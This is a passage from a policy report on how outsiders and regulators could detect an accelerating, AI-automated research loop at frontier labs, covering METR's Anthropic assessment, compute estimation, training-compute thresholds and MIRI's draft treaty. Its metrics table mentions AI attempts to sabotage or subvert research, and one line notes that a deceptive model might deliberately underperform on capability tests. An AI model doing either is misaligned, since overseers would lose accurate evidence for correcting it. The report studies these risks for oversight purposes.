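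McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed of progress in the coming weeks, including where the company stood against its policy. He described METR's work as separate from the embedded evaluators that Anthropic had committed to hosting. Anthropic decided whether to admit METR for the assessment, what to show it and what the public could read afterwards. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It had no legal right of entry if they refused.

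## What can be measured from outside: chips, power, hiring, spending and releases

Analysts without an invitation like METR's have to infer a company's pace from things they can count themselves. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics for tracking how much AI research is automated and what effects this has, but most of them require records that only the company holds.

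### Fourteen metrics and who can collect them

The metrics fall into four groups, depending on where the data come from.

| Group | Metric | Who could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 1. AI performance on research tasks | Outsiders, for models they can use |
| | 2. AI alone, people alone and mixed teams on the same tasks | Outsiders, for models they can use, at considerable cost |
| | 3. How often a company's safeguards catch a model told to sabotage research | The company |
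| | 4. Misaligned behaviour in tests | Outsiders, for models they can use |
| | 5. Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed score | Outsiders roughly, for released models |
| Surveys | 6. Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | The company |
| | 7. AI's part in major decisions, such as launching a training run | The company |
| Daily operations | 8. How researchers spend their time | The company |
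| | 9. Defects in AI-written code and analysis, by level of review | The company |
| | 10. Attempts by AI systems to subvert real research | The company |
| Organisation | 11. Number of researchers and the spread of their performance | Outsiders for numbers, the company for performance |
| | 12. How compute is split between uses | Outsiders roughly, the company in detail |
| | 13. Compute as a share of research spending | The company |
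| | 14. What AI systems may do without human approval | The company |

Chan and colleagues name headcount and the distribution of compute as feasible starting points for outsiders. The other entries in the last column follow from what each measurement requires. Anyone can test a released model on research tasks, for example, but testing a company's safeguards requires a realistic copy of its internal systems.

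Ten of the metrics help measure how much of the research AI does, but only five help measure how fast AI is improving. Metrics 3, 4, 9 and 10 concern only oversight, meaning whether people still understand the research well enough to correct it. Metric 5 measures pace most directly, but it requires knowing a model's training compute, which many frontier developers stopped disclosing in 2024.

Tests of a model's abilities can give early warning, because a model can do a task before a company relies on it to do so. Many of the other metrics record automation that has already happened, and Chan and colleagues warn that there may be much less time to intervene by then. They also point out that automation and the pace of research may not rise together. If people still do 5% of the research at their old speed and AI does the rest instantly, the company can work at most 20 times as fast as before.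 If AI takes over the last 5%, that limit disappears and the pace jumps, but someone tracking the automated share would only see it rise from 95% to 100%.

### Data centres and chips

Large AI data centres are hard to hide. They produce so much heat that most of their cooling equipment sits outside, where analysts can count the units, and the fans on each unit, in satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its staff use this count:

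IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment can draw. Dividing it by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server's other power use, gives the number of chips. Epoch AI converts that number into H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak performance. It checks the results against building permits and company statements.

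The method works well for individual buildings. At a Google building in Omaha it gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its coverage is incomplete, however. In late November 2026 Epoch AI was tracking 96 sites with a total of 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. Earlier that month it estimated that it covered 45% of the world's AI compute (90% interval: 30% to 78%). It can miss obscure sites, and there are many centres below 100 megawatts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says that Epoch AI's published method lacks detail on how to analyse the images, which makes the work harder to repeat.

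Using existing chips to run AI researchers would leave the buildings unchanged. It might raise power use by filling idle hours, since these sites draw on average only 60% to 80% of their capacity. A long training run or customers in other time zones would also raise power use. The site's operator and its electricity supplier could notice the increase within days. But Epoch AI estimates capacity rather than actual use, so it would detect no change until builders cleared land for the next site.

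Chip purchases show even less about a particular developer. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips from cloud companies, as Epoch AI notes, so a sale to Microsoft or Amazon doesn't show who will use the chips. The terms for individual data centres are often secret. Chips also go into service roughly six weeks to six months after Nvidia records the sale.

Extra orders caused by the loop would also be hard to distinguish from ordinary growth, which is already fast. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

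### An example of compute accounting

If a software feedback loop can run on existing chips, the most useful thing to know is how a developer divides its compute. The first step is to estimate the total. OpenAI is the easiest case because it is the only frontier developer that has directly disclosed its capacity over time in units of power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The interval is wide because OpenAI rounded its figures, may have included power for cooling, and did not say which chips it had. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) says it is debatable whether to count the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers, which may equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet.

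An analyst could then allow for idle time, subtract the compute needed for public traffic, and treat the rest as research compute. The numbers below are illustrative. The capacity range is similar to Epoch AI's range for OpenAI, the share in use is taken from Epoch's figures for average power draw, and the traffic figures are invented.

| Term, in millions of H100 equivalents | Central value | Range |
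|---|---|---|
| Total capacity | 1.70 | 1.20 to 2.20 |
| Share in use | 70% | 60% to 80% |
| Capacity in use | 1.19 | 0.80 to 1.58 |
| Public traffic | 0.60 | 0.35 to 0.85 |
| Left for research | 0.59 | 0.13 to 1.05 |

The error in the last row comes from combining the errors in the two rows above it, assuming that they are independent:

√(0.39² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.46

The top of the final range is eight times the bottom. Suppose the company doubles the compute it gives to AI researchers, from 0.1 to 0.2 million H100 equivalents. This would be a major change in how it does research, but the increase is less than a quarter of the error in the remainder. If the company took those chips from experiments designed by people, the remainder wouldn't change.

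Analysts can partly avoid this problem by tracking the trend, since an error that stays the same every year does not affect the trend's direction. But a software loop would also reduce the compute needed to run models. If serving the same traffic took a third as much compute, the traffic term would fall from 0.6 million to 0.2 million H100 equivalents, freeing 0.4 million for research. An analyst who still used last year's compute per request would miss this change.

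Leaked financial figures can provide a rough split between research and serving compute without the subtraction. Using documents shown to investors, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on serving its models, which puts research and training at 74% of the total. The documents included projections for the last quarter, and Epoch AI had to guess how many years OpenAI had spread some research costs over.

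In 2025 the split was roughly even, so the research share fell substantially, even though OpenAI's spending on research and training compute rose to a projected $9 billion, according to Epoch AI. Research can grow while its share shrinks. These figures also don't separate the compute used to run AI researchers from other research compute, and outsiders may get them months after the spending, if at all.

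The financial and physical evidence can also conflict. An OpenAI memo estimated that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's data centre capacity at the end of 2025, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud compute that year. Epoch AI suggests several explanations, including growth late in the year, cheaper chips and different accounting. If analysts can't reconcile estimates of a company's total compute, they have little chance of detecting a modest shift in how that compute is used.

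### Spending, hiring and publication

Large cloud companies report their capital spending every quarter, but the totals cover many customers and products. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. Research automation could push spending higher, but so could demand for AI products. The cloud companies would also be responding to a developer's request for more capacity, and the developer might not make that request until long after its research had sped up.

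Metric 13, compute's share of research spending, is more relevant because it should rise as AI replaces salaried work. But a large training run or more expensive chips would also raise it, and calculating it requires the developer's accounts.

Headcount may be a misleading sign of automation, because it could stay high or rise as long as some of the work needs people. AI tools make each person more productive, so people are likely to become more valuable before full automation. Outsiders can estimate headcount from sources such as LinkedIn, but it also depends on funding, the labour market and changes of strategy.

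Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, suggest tracking whom a company hires and lays off. If it lays off junior engineers and recruits research scientists, it may expect to automate engineering soon. But they warn that this indicator could lag if automation moves quickly, because a company might sideline employees before changing whom it hires and fires.

Publication is an even weaker sign. A software loop would give a company more results to publish but also a stronger reason to keep them from competitors. Outsiders might notice fewer papers on training methods, but only months after the work, and ordinary commercial secrecy would produce the same decline. Developers stopped disclosing training compute while the pace at Anthropic, as METR later measured it, was still at its old level.

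### Prices

Chip rental prices can react faster. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd argues that these prices should move towards the value of the work AI can do on the chips. Renting an H100 cost about $2 an hour when he wrote in 2026. If AI could fully replace a human remote worker, he thinks the price could approach a typical American office wage of about $50 an hour. Rental prices had historically fallen by about 30% a year, but had just risen by 30% in four months.

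A software loop would raise chip rental prices if developers bid against each other for chips to run AI researchers. A popular product would also raise them, and Todd cites Anthropic's coding tools as a possible cause of the rise. Analysts could spot a price change within weeks, but they couldn't tell from it which company was responsible. A developer could also avoid renting more chips by reassigning those it already had on long contracts.

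### Jumps between releases

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Claude Mythos appeared about two months later, initially without a full release. On Anthropic's own capability index, Mythos represented about six months of progress at the old pace, made in two months. Todd notes that if full release took another month, the same progress took three months. The apparent pace is therefore three times the old one when measured to Mythos's first appearance, but twice when measured to its full release.

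Todd considered four explanations for the jump. Anthropic might have been lucky or catching up with competitors. It might have used an unusually large training run that it could not keep repeating; Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested a model about five times larger. The model might have learned general skills that would keep improving quickly. Or AI might have made Anthropic's researchers far more productive. Todd thought the first two explanations most plausible, and estimated that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.2.

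METR later found that the acceleration had lasted, though Todd may still have been right about its causes in the spring. Public benchmark results showed signs of it many months before METR published, but a careful analyst had good reasons to discount them.

Anthropic kept other 2026 models internal for longer. When METR published in November, Anthropic had held one of them for more than three months after training, although it seems to have released a close relative in the meantime. Until METR published, outsiders did not know how long Anthropic had held the model.

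Comparing the training compute of successive releases can also mislead. GPT-5's final training run took less compute than GPT-4.5's, although OpenAI's total spending on research and training compute was rising. Someone comparing the two runs might credit better software with the whole improvement and overlook the extra compute for experiments. The problem is general, because final training runs were a small share of research and development compute spending at all three companies Epoch AI examined: OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

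### Why more data may not settle the dispute

Even with better measurements, people would still disagree about what comes next. *When AI Builds AI* reports on a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, held in July 2025. Participants from frontier AI companies, government, universities and civil society broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and worth preparing for, but disagreed widely about how likely it was.

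Toner and colleagues describe four ways automation could develop. AI could increasingly take over the research, and the software loop could then either speed up or peter out. Some tasks could resist automation and hold back the rest. Or progress could keep creating new kinds of work that only people can do. In all four cases AI does more of the existing work at first, so early data would fit any of them.

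People can also explain away results that seem to contradict their views. At the time of the workshop, AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone expecting slow progress could see this as evidence of limited general intelligence, while someone expecting fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict that the models would soon catch up. People also interpret successes differently. If AI takes over a growing share of research tasks, those expecting fast progress think this will speed up automation of the rest. Those expecting slow progress reply that companies are automating the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, so the hard ones will remain.

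The most informative evidence might come very late. Toner and colleagues arrange research tasks as a ladder, from engineering to running experiments, then proposing ideas, then setting research strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs and expect little data on progress there until shortly before full automation. They suggest timing how quickly AI moves up the lower rungs, which could help if the harder rungs follow a similar pattern.

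This pessimism applies more to forecasts than to measurements of the present, such as METR's at Anthropic. But a company that has doubled its speed could still be on any of the four paths, so Toner and colleagues still want better indicators. They consider three signs from inside companies especially feasible to collect: the gap between internal and released models, measurements of research progress, and researchers' own impressions. Outsiders can get these only if the company or its staff are willing to share them.

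Without that cooperation, outsiders might first notice the loop through its effects on the rest of the economy. Workshop participants disagreed about how soon those effects would appear. Some expected AI that excelled at AI research to be good at most other work too. Others thought it would need new data, or a lot of trial and error, in each field. Toner and colleagues point out that a delay before the wider effects could give governments time to respond. But it would help only governments that already knew what was happening inside the company, because those relying on economic effects would also be warned later.

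## Laws triggered by training compute

If outsiders can't infer a company's pace from its chips, spending or releases, the law could require the company to report it. The main laws on frontier AI apply only to models or developers above a training-compute threshold, set in FLOP. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what people can measure in practice.

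### What each law counts

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies had to tell the government about any such model they were developing or planning to develop, report how they protected it from theft, and share the results of safety tests (Heim and Koessler 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). The order hardly applied to anyone before President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, knew of no model that had crossed 10^26 by the end of 2024. But companies had to report once they planned to train such a model, whether or not they intended to release it.

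The European Union's AI Act sets its line ten times lower, at 10^25. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this line poses "systemic risk", and its preamble says the count should include pre-training (the main training run), synthetic data generation, and fine-tuning. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the line or of learning that it will. It must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. A company can contest the presumption by showing that its model isn't capable enough to pose systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the line as posing systemic risk.

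The threshold is still 10^25 in the Act as amended in July 2026, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces. The European Commission can change the threshold to reflect better algorithms or hardware without new legislation. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) described the figure as an initial one.

A model that the company never releases probably falls outside these rules. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, the Act regulates only models that companies place on the EU market and excludes models used for research and development before then. Stix and colleagues pointed out that the Act covers AI systems a company supplies for its own use, but the 10^25 threshold is in a separate chapter on general-purpose models. If the company releases the model, it must assess risks from the model's development as well as its use,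 so the period before release gets some scrutiny.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material changes. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold. It becomes a "large frontier developer", with more duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Every frontier developer must publish a report on a new frontier model when it deploys the model, which means making it available to a third party. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and give the state confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

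The version of New York's RAISE Act that the governor approved in December 2025 defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million on compute to train frontier models (JD Supra, *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*). The 2026 amendment replaced this threshold with California's $500 million revenue test (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*) and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

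Lawyers describe the reach of New York's RAISE Act differently. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the law applies to developers that make their models available in New York. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* says it applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" there, which could include an unreleased model built in the state.

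| | Line, in FLOP | When the main duties begin | A model never released |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order (revoked) | 10^26 | When the company plans to train | Caught |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Within two weeks of crossing the line or knowing that the model will | Probably not caught |
| SB 53 | 10^26, plus a revenue test for large developers | Developer status at the start of training, public report at release | The developer is covered, but owes no public report on the model |
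| RAISE Act | 10^26, plus the same revenue test | Public report at release | Depends on how widely the law reaches |

### How software progress erodes a fixed line

A fixed number of FLOP buys more capability every year. If algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor g each year, the time it takes for the compute needed to reach a given capability to fall tenfold is:

t = log 10 / log g years

The table applies this to a model that needs exactly 10^26 FLOP today.

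| Efficiency gain per year | Time to a tenfold saving | FLOP needed for the same capability after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 27-fold (three times the pace of the first row) | 8.4 months | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 59,000-fold (ten times the pace of the first row) | 2.5 months | 1.7 × 10^21 |

In the first row, a company could match today's 10^26 model after 25 months while staying at the EU's threshold and well below the American one. The second row uses the best guess from the Epoch AI essay. Nobody has observed progress as fast as in the bottom row, and limits on software might stop it long before the year was over. But Forethought's median assumption was that full automation would make software progress eight times faster, so a few months at about this pace is plausible enough to plan for.

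None of the procedures for changing the compute threshold is fast enough for such a pace. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions by the start of 2027 and every year after that, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to check at least every couple of months whether a threshold needed updating, and more often if efficiency improved faster. With checks two months apart, the training compute needed for the same capability would still fall about sixfold between checks at the rate in the bottom row.

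It also isn't clear whether to raise or lower the threshold. To track a constant level of capability, it would have to fall as training becomes more efficient. But cheaper training also lets more companies build models of that capability, so a lower threshold would bring in startups and academics. California's review is meant to keep the definition focused on frontier models, which would usually mean raising the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26. A fixed threshold could therefore cover far too many models while missing some dangerous ones below it.

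### Capability that the count misses

A model can also improve with little or no additional training compute, for example by reasoning for longer when it answers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1 models, released in September 2024. The smaller one, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

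Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount of compute at run time usually reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. For mathematics and coding, they estimate that using 100,000 to a million times as much at run time can reduce it by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. This would be ruinously expensive for a product with millions of users, but a company might accept the expense for a few valuable research problems. None of the laws counts run-time compute.

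These gains have limits. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) doubts that a model at the level of GPT-4 could make good use of 100,000 times its normal run-time compute, because getting past each plateau takes scientists and engineers a lot of time. In a software feedback loop, AI systems could do much of that work. The paper also considers counting run-time compute toward the threshold, but then the same model could be above the threshold for one user and below it for another, depending on how each used it.

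Reinforcement learning complicates these thresholds because it adds compute after pre-training. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the compute and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. A year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates of 10% to 20% for everything after pre-training, and many observers expected the share to rise. California's decision to count this compute now looks better than Heim and Koessler's advice. Even a complete count can be misleading, because a little extra training may add a lot of capability. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

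Distillation trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one, and the larger model's compute can go uncounted. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this and similar ways of reusing models can cut training compute by up to a factor of ten, and they recommend that regulators adjust for it. The original RAISE Act covered distilled models if their training cost more than $5 million in compute. SB 53 has no such clause, and Davis Wright Tremaine mentions only the threshold of 10^26 operations when defining a frontier model under the amended RAISE Act.

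There is also no standard method for deciding which activities to include when counting compute, according to *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025). Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a company should count failed runs, and what happens if models keep learning after release. Their most relevant example is a covered model that largely automates the discovery of a new architecture, which the company then uses to train a successor with less compute than the threshold. Should the successor be covered because a covered model helped to invent its design? What if people also contributed a lot, or if the successor goes on to design another model? SB 53 does not clearly answer these questions, because it adds up compute only when a developer modifies an existing model, and this successor would be new.

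### Small developers below the line

Critics of thresholds often treat three problems as one, though they need different remedies. The most familiar is that small developers may build dangerous models below the threshold. Heim and Koessler put the hardware cost of a 10^26 training run at about $70 million at low 2024 rental prices, so a tenfold saving would cut it to $7 million. Their figures also imply that the price of compute halves about every 25 months, which would further reduce the cost to about $3.5 million in the first row of the table. California's legislators acknowledged this problem in SB 53, which includes a finding that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

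This failure would come later if the leading company kept its new methods secret during a software explosion. Small developers would benefit only once the methods leaked or others rediscovered them, and by then the leader would be much further ahead.

The revenue test leaves a more worrying gap. A company funded by investors that used its chips for research instead of products could train enormous models with very little revenue. In California it would still be a frontier developer, but not a large one, so it would be exempt from the requirements for a safety framework and reports on internal use. New York's original test would have covered such a company because of its spending on compute. The amendment made the law simpler for companies that operate in both states, but it removed that coverage.

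### A covered developer that speeds up

The failure specific to a software-only intelligence explosion is that a company already above the training-compute threshold can accelerate without triggering any further signal, because the threshold shows only whether a company has crossed it.

A regulator with exact compute figures for every training run could still miss an acceleration in software progress. Suppose a developer with a fixed stock of chips trains two models a year, each with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, while the efficiency of its training methods rises threefold in the first year and 27-fold in the second. The regulator would record the same figure for all four runs. In effective compute, measured against the methods at the start, a run with the methods available at the end of the first year would be worth 9 × 10^26 FLOP, and one at the end of the second about 2.4 × 10^28.

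The largest companies also have so much compute that crossing the threshold of 10^26 operations means little. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. If all of those chips worked on one training run at 40% of their peak speed, they would reach 10^26 operations in about 40 hours. A real company spreads its chips over many sites and uses, but it could still cross the threshold routinely without changing its research.

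The regulator would need information beyond training compute, such as how quickly efficiency was rising or how much research AI systems were doing. Lowering the threshold would not provide it, since the company is already covered, and neither would measuring training compute more accurately. A threshold can determine which companies must report this information, but the reporting requirement itself has to be written separately.

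### Duties that begin at release

Other duties apply too late because they depend on a particular model or its release. When METR's assessment ended, Anthropic owed no public report under SB 53 on the three models it had not yet released. Giving an outside evaluator access would not have changed this, because the law's definition of deployment excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model.

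The public report can therefore appear after several unreleased models have helped to build the one it describes. The confidential summaries of internal risk assessments can come earlier, but by default they are due every three months, which is slightly longer than a tenfold saving takes in the fastest case.

This problem has a fairly straightforward legal remedy, unlike the problem of a covered developer that accelerates. Legislators could start the duty when a company plans a training run, as the 2023 order did, or when it first uses a model internally. But a company would report a planned run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP the same way whether research was moving at its old pace or ten times faster.

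### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as an "initial filter", followed by closer examination of the models that exceed them. They accept that compute is a poor measure of danger, because training compute correlates with how well a model predicts data, which correlates with its capabilities, which correlate with risk, and each link is imperfect. But a company can estimate training compute before it trains anything, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model's design. It is also hard to reduce compute without making the model worse, at least with a given set of methods. Capability tests are more informative, but companies can run them only during or after training, and can choose tests that make their models look good.

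On this view, a company's acceleration after crossing the threshold isn't evidence that the threshold has failed, because the company is already subject to testing and reporting duties that should reveal what its models can do. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, so the burden on the rest of the industry is small.

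This is a good defence of using compute to choose whom to regulate. It is weaker on timing, because Heim and Koessler expected the relationship between compute and risk to change gradually. That was reasonable in 2024, but it would be wrong in a software explosion. Effective compute would reflect the acceleration, but they advised against regulating by it because outsiders could not measure it reliably and publishing it might reveal a company's algorithmic progress. They thought companies could use the measure internally. An inspector with access to company records could probably use it too, though the result would depend on the choice of benchmark.

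Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, is much more sceptical. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that nobody has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over another threshold. Small models often beat much larger ones, in many cases because of better data and training methods. Aya 23 8B, for example, easily outperformed BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5% as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Hooker also doubts that researchers can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale, which makes any threshold partly a guess.

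Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misunderstands what thresholds are for. They are right that an imperfect proxy can still be a useful filter, but her examples show how quickly a filter can go out of date. Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released that year, and a risk index based on several measures of performance. That would cope better with ordinary efficiency gains, but the percentile would still be calculated from released models, so it would not count the best models of a company that kept them internal.

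### Other ways to set the trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate developers instead of models. Their sample law covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to this year. It would cover a well-funded laboratory with no revenue, and regulators would not have to decide whether a distilled or redesigned model counted. The duties could also extend to matters that can't be traced to a single model, such as how a company guards a valuable algorithm or monitors its own automated research. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar case, arguing that reasoning models caught the older thresholds "flat-footed".

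A trigger based on company spending largely solves the problem of duties that apply only after a model is released, if legislators attach those duties to the company's activities from the outset. But it is no more sensitive to acceleration than a compute trigger, because a company spending $5 billion a year is above the threshold before its software loop starts and stays there afterwards. Small companies would remain exempt, which Ball and Ramakrishnan consider an advantage because it spares startups and concentrates scarce government expertise on a few firms.

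A capability trigger could respond to acceleration, because a new duty would begin each time a model passed a test. The EU already partly allows for this, since a model can qualify through its evaluated capabilities as well as its compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that such a trigger would give companies a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. Heim and Koessler note that a company or a deceptive model might also deliberately do badly on the test. Capability tests therefore work better as a duty for companies that another trigger already covers than as a way to decide which companies to cover.

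The last option is to count total compute, as New York's original law did in a limited way by adding up spending on frontier training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists run-time compute, distillation and fine-tuning that takes little compute among the weaknesses of counting only one model's training. A wider total could include all of these, as well as experiments and the compute used to run AI researchers. On fixed hardware, the company's overall total would stay flat, but its research total would rise if it moved chips from customers to research. That rise would be a real but small signal. OpenAI already used roughly half of its compute for research and training in 2025, so moving all the rest would only double the research total, however much faster the research became.

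## A draft treaty that limits research as well as chips

Existing laws mostly ask companies for information. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes far more drastic measures. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence until it is safe. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that caps AI training, inspects almost all AI chips and restricts research into better algorithms. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), centred on compute. The restrictions on research make the MIRI draft unusually relevant to a software-only intelligence explosion.

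### What the draft restricts

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Other training above 10^22 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Holding chips with more computing power than 16 H100s in one cluster | The state must register the cluster within 120 days and place it in a monitored facility |

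The ban on training starts at a hundredth of California's threshold. It would have prohibited training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the frontier in 2025, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 that year, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares a cluster of that size to a well-funded university laboratory's. OpenAI's fleet was estimated to be more than 100,000 times larger.

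The researchers calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The cluster limit would therefore allow someone with a small unregistered cluster to train small models, but would make a banned run impractically slow.

The restricted research includes training methods that would significantly increase general capabilities or dramatically reduce the compute they need. It also includes decentralised training that could escape monitoring, and work on better AI chips. A technical body with representatives from the member states would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under supervision. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. The article covers only training methods, but the commentary extends the restriction to algorithms for inference, which means running a finished model.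 Negotiators would have to settle whether inference is covered, because a model can improve a lot during inference without further training.

### Why limits on chips were not enough

Scher and colleagues argue that a treaty limiting only compute would let AI keep improving through better algorithms. They use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. The largest cluster that could safely go unmonitored would shrink at the same rate, from 16 H100s to about five after one year, two after two years and 0.6 after three. An H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PCs, according to MIRI, so inspectors would have to monitor home computers within about three and a half to five years. The researchers doubt that such monitoring is possible and think it would be wrong.

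A software explosion would shorten that period. At a 27-fold improvement each year, the safe cluster size would fall below one H100 in about ten months. Even without an explosion, three-fold a year may be too low an estimate. In December 2025 MIRI published an analysis suggesting that "catch-up" algorithmic progress might be 60-fold a year.

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold by one estimate, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. An entirely different approach to AI might need so little compute that chip limits would hardly matter.

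The draft lets the head of the technical body change thresholds immediately for 30 days, before the United States and China have to agree. This is much faster than California's annual review. But a lower threshold only helps if inspectors can find the clusters it covers. The researchers think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100, so the limit of 16 already depends heavily on sales records, domestic police work and informants.

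### Watching purchases and controlling use

Watching chip purchases would not reveal a software loop, which needs no new hardware. Controlling how companies use the chips they already own could still slow or stop it, because the loop has to run on those chips.

The draft treaty tracks new chips from the factory onwards and requires states to find existing ones and accept continuous inspection of how their owners use them. Scher and colleagues argue that the old chips can't be ignored even if new ones soon far outnumber them, because the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, and a small share of the world's stock could still be enough for a dangerous project.

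This control would work best when a company tries to turn a discovery into a better model. Suppose a company's AI researchers find a training method that is ten times as efficient. The company would need approval to use it in any training run above 10^22 FLOP, and the inspectors would refuse because the method was not on the approved list. The company could still use it in smaller runs, or improve its models' prompts and tools without training anything. The loop would probably slow a great deal but might not stop.

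It would be harder to prevent the discovery itself. AI systems do research through inference, which the draft allows on existing models so that people can keep using products like ChatGPT. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that inspectors could detect the training of a new model much more easily than forbidden research by an existing one. In August 2025 they did not think existing models were clearly capable enough for this to matter much. That assumption looks out of date, because METR found a year later that AI was probably the main reason Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed.

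Scher and colleagues warn that once a model can automate much of AI development, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would take more invasive measures. This is one of their main reasons for wanting to stop early. The abstract of their conference version, published in July 2026, still described the proposal as technically sufficient "if implemented today", a more optimistic claim than it had been in 2025.

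### Whether compute caps slow software progress

Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the treaty, had already studied whether limits on compute would also limit algorithmic research. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), he catalogued 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models, and estimated how much compute the original researchers used in their published experiments and how fast their hardware was. About half of the innovations would have been possible under a cap on total compute equal to that used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and about half under a cap on hardware speed equal to eight H100 chips. He concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

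Nine of the innovations needed almost no computation, in most cases because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Some still needed a lot of hardware. Developing ZeRO, a technique for spreading a model's training over many chips, took little computation but used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

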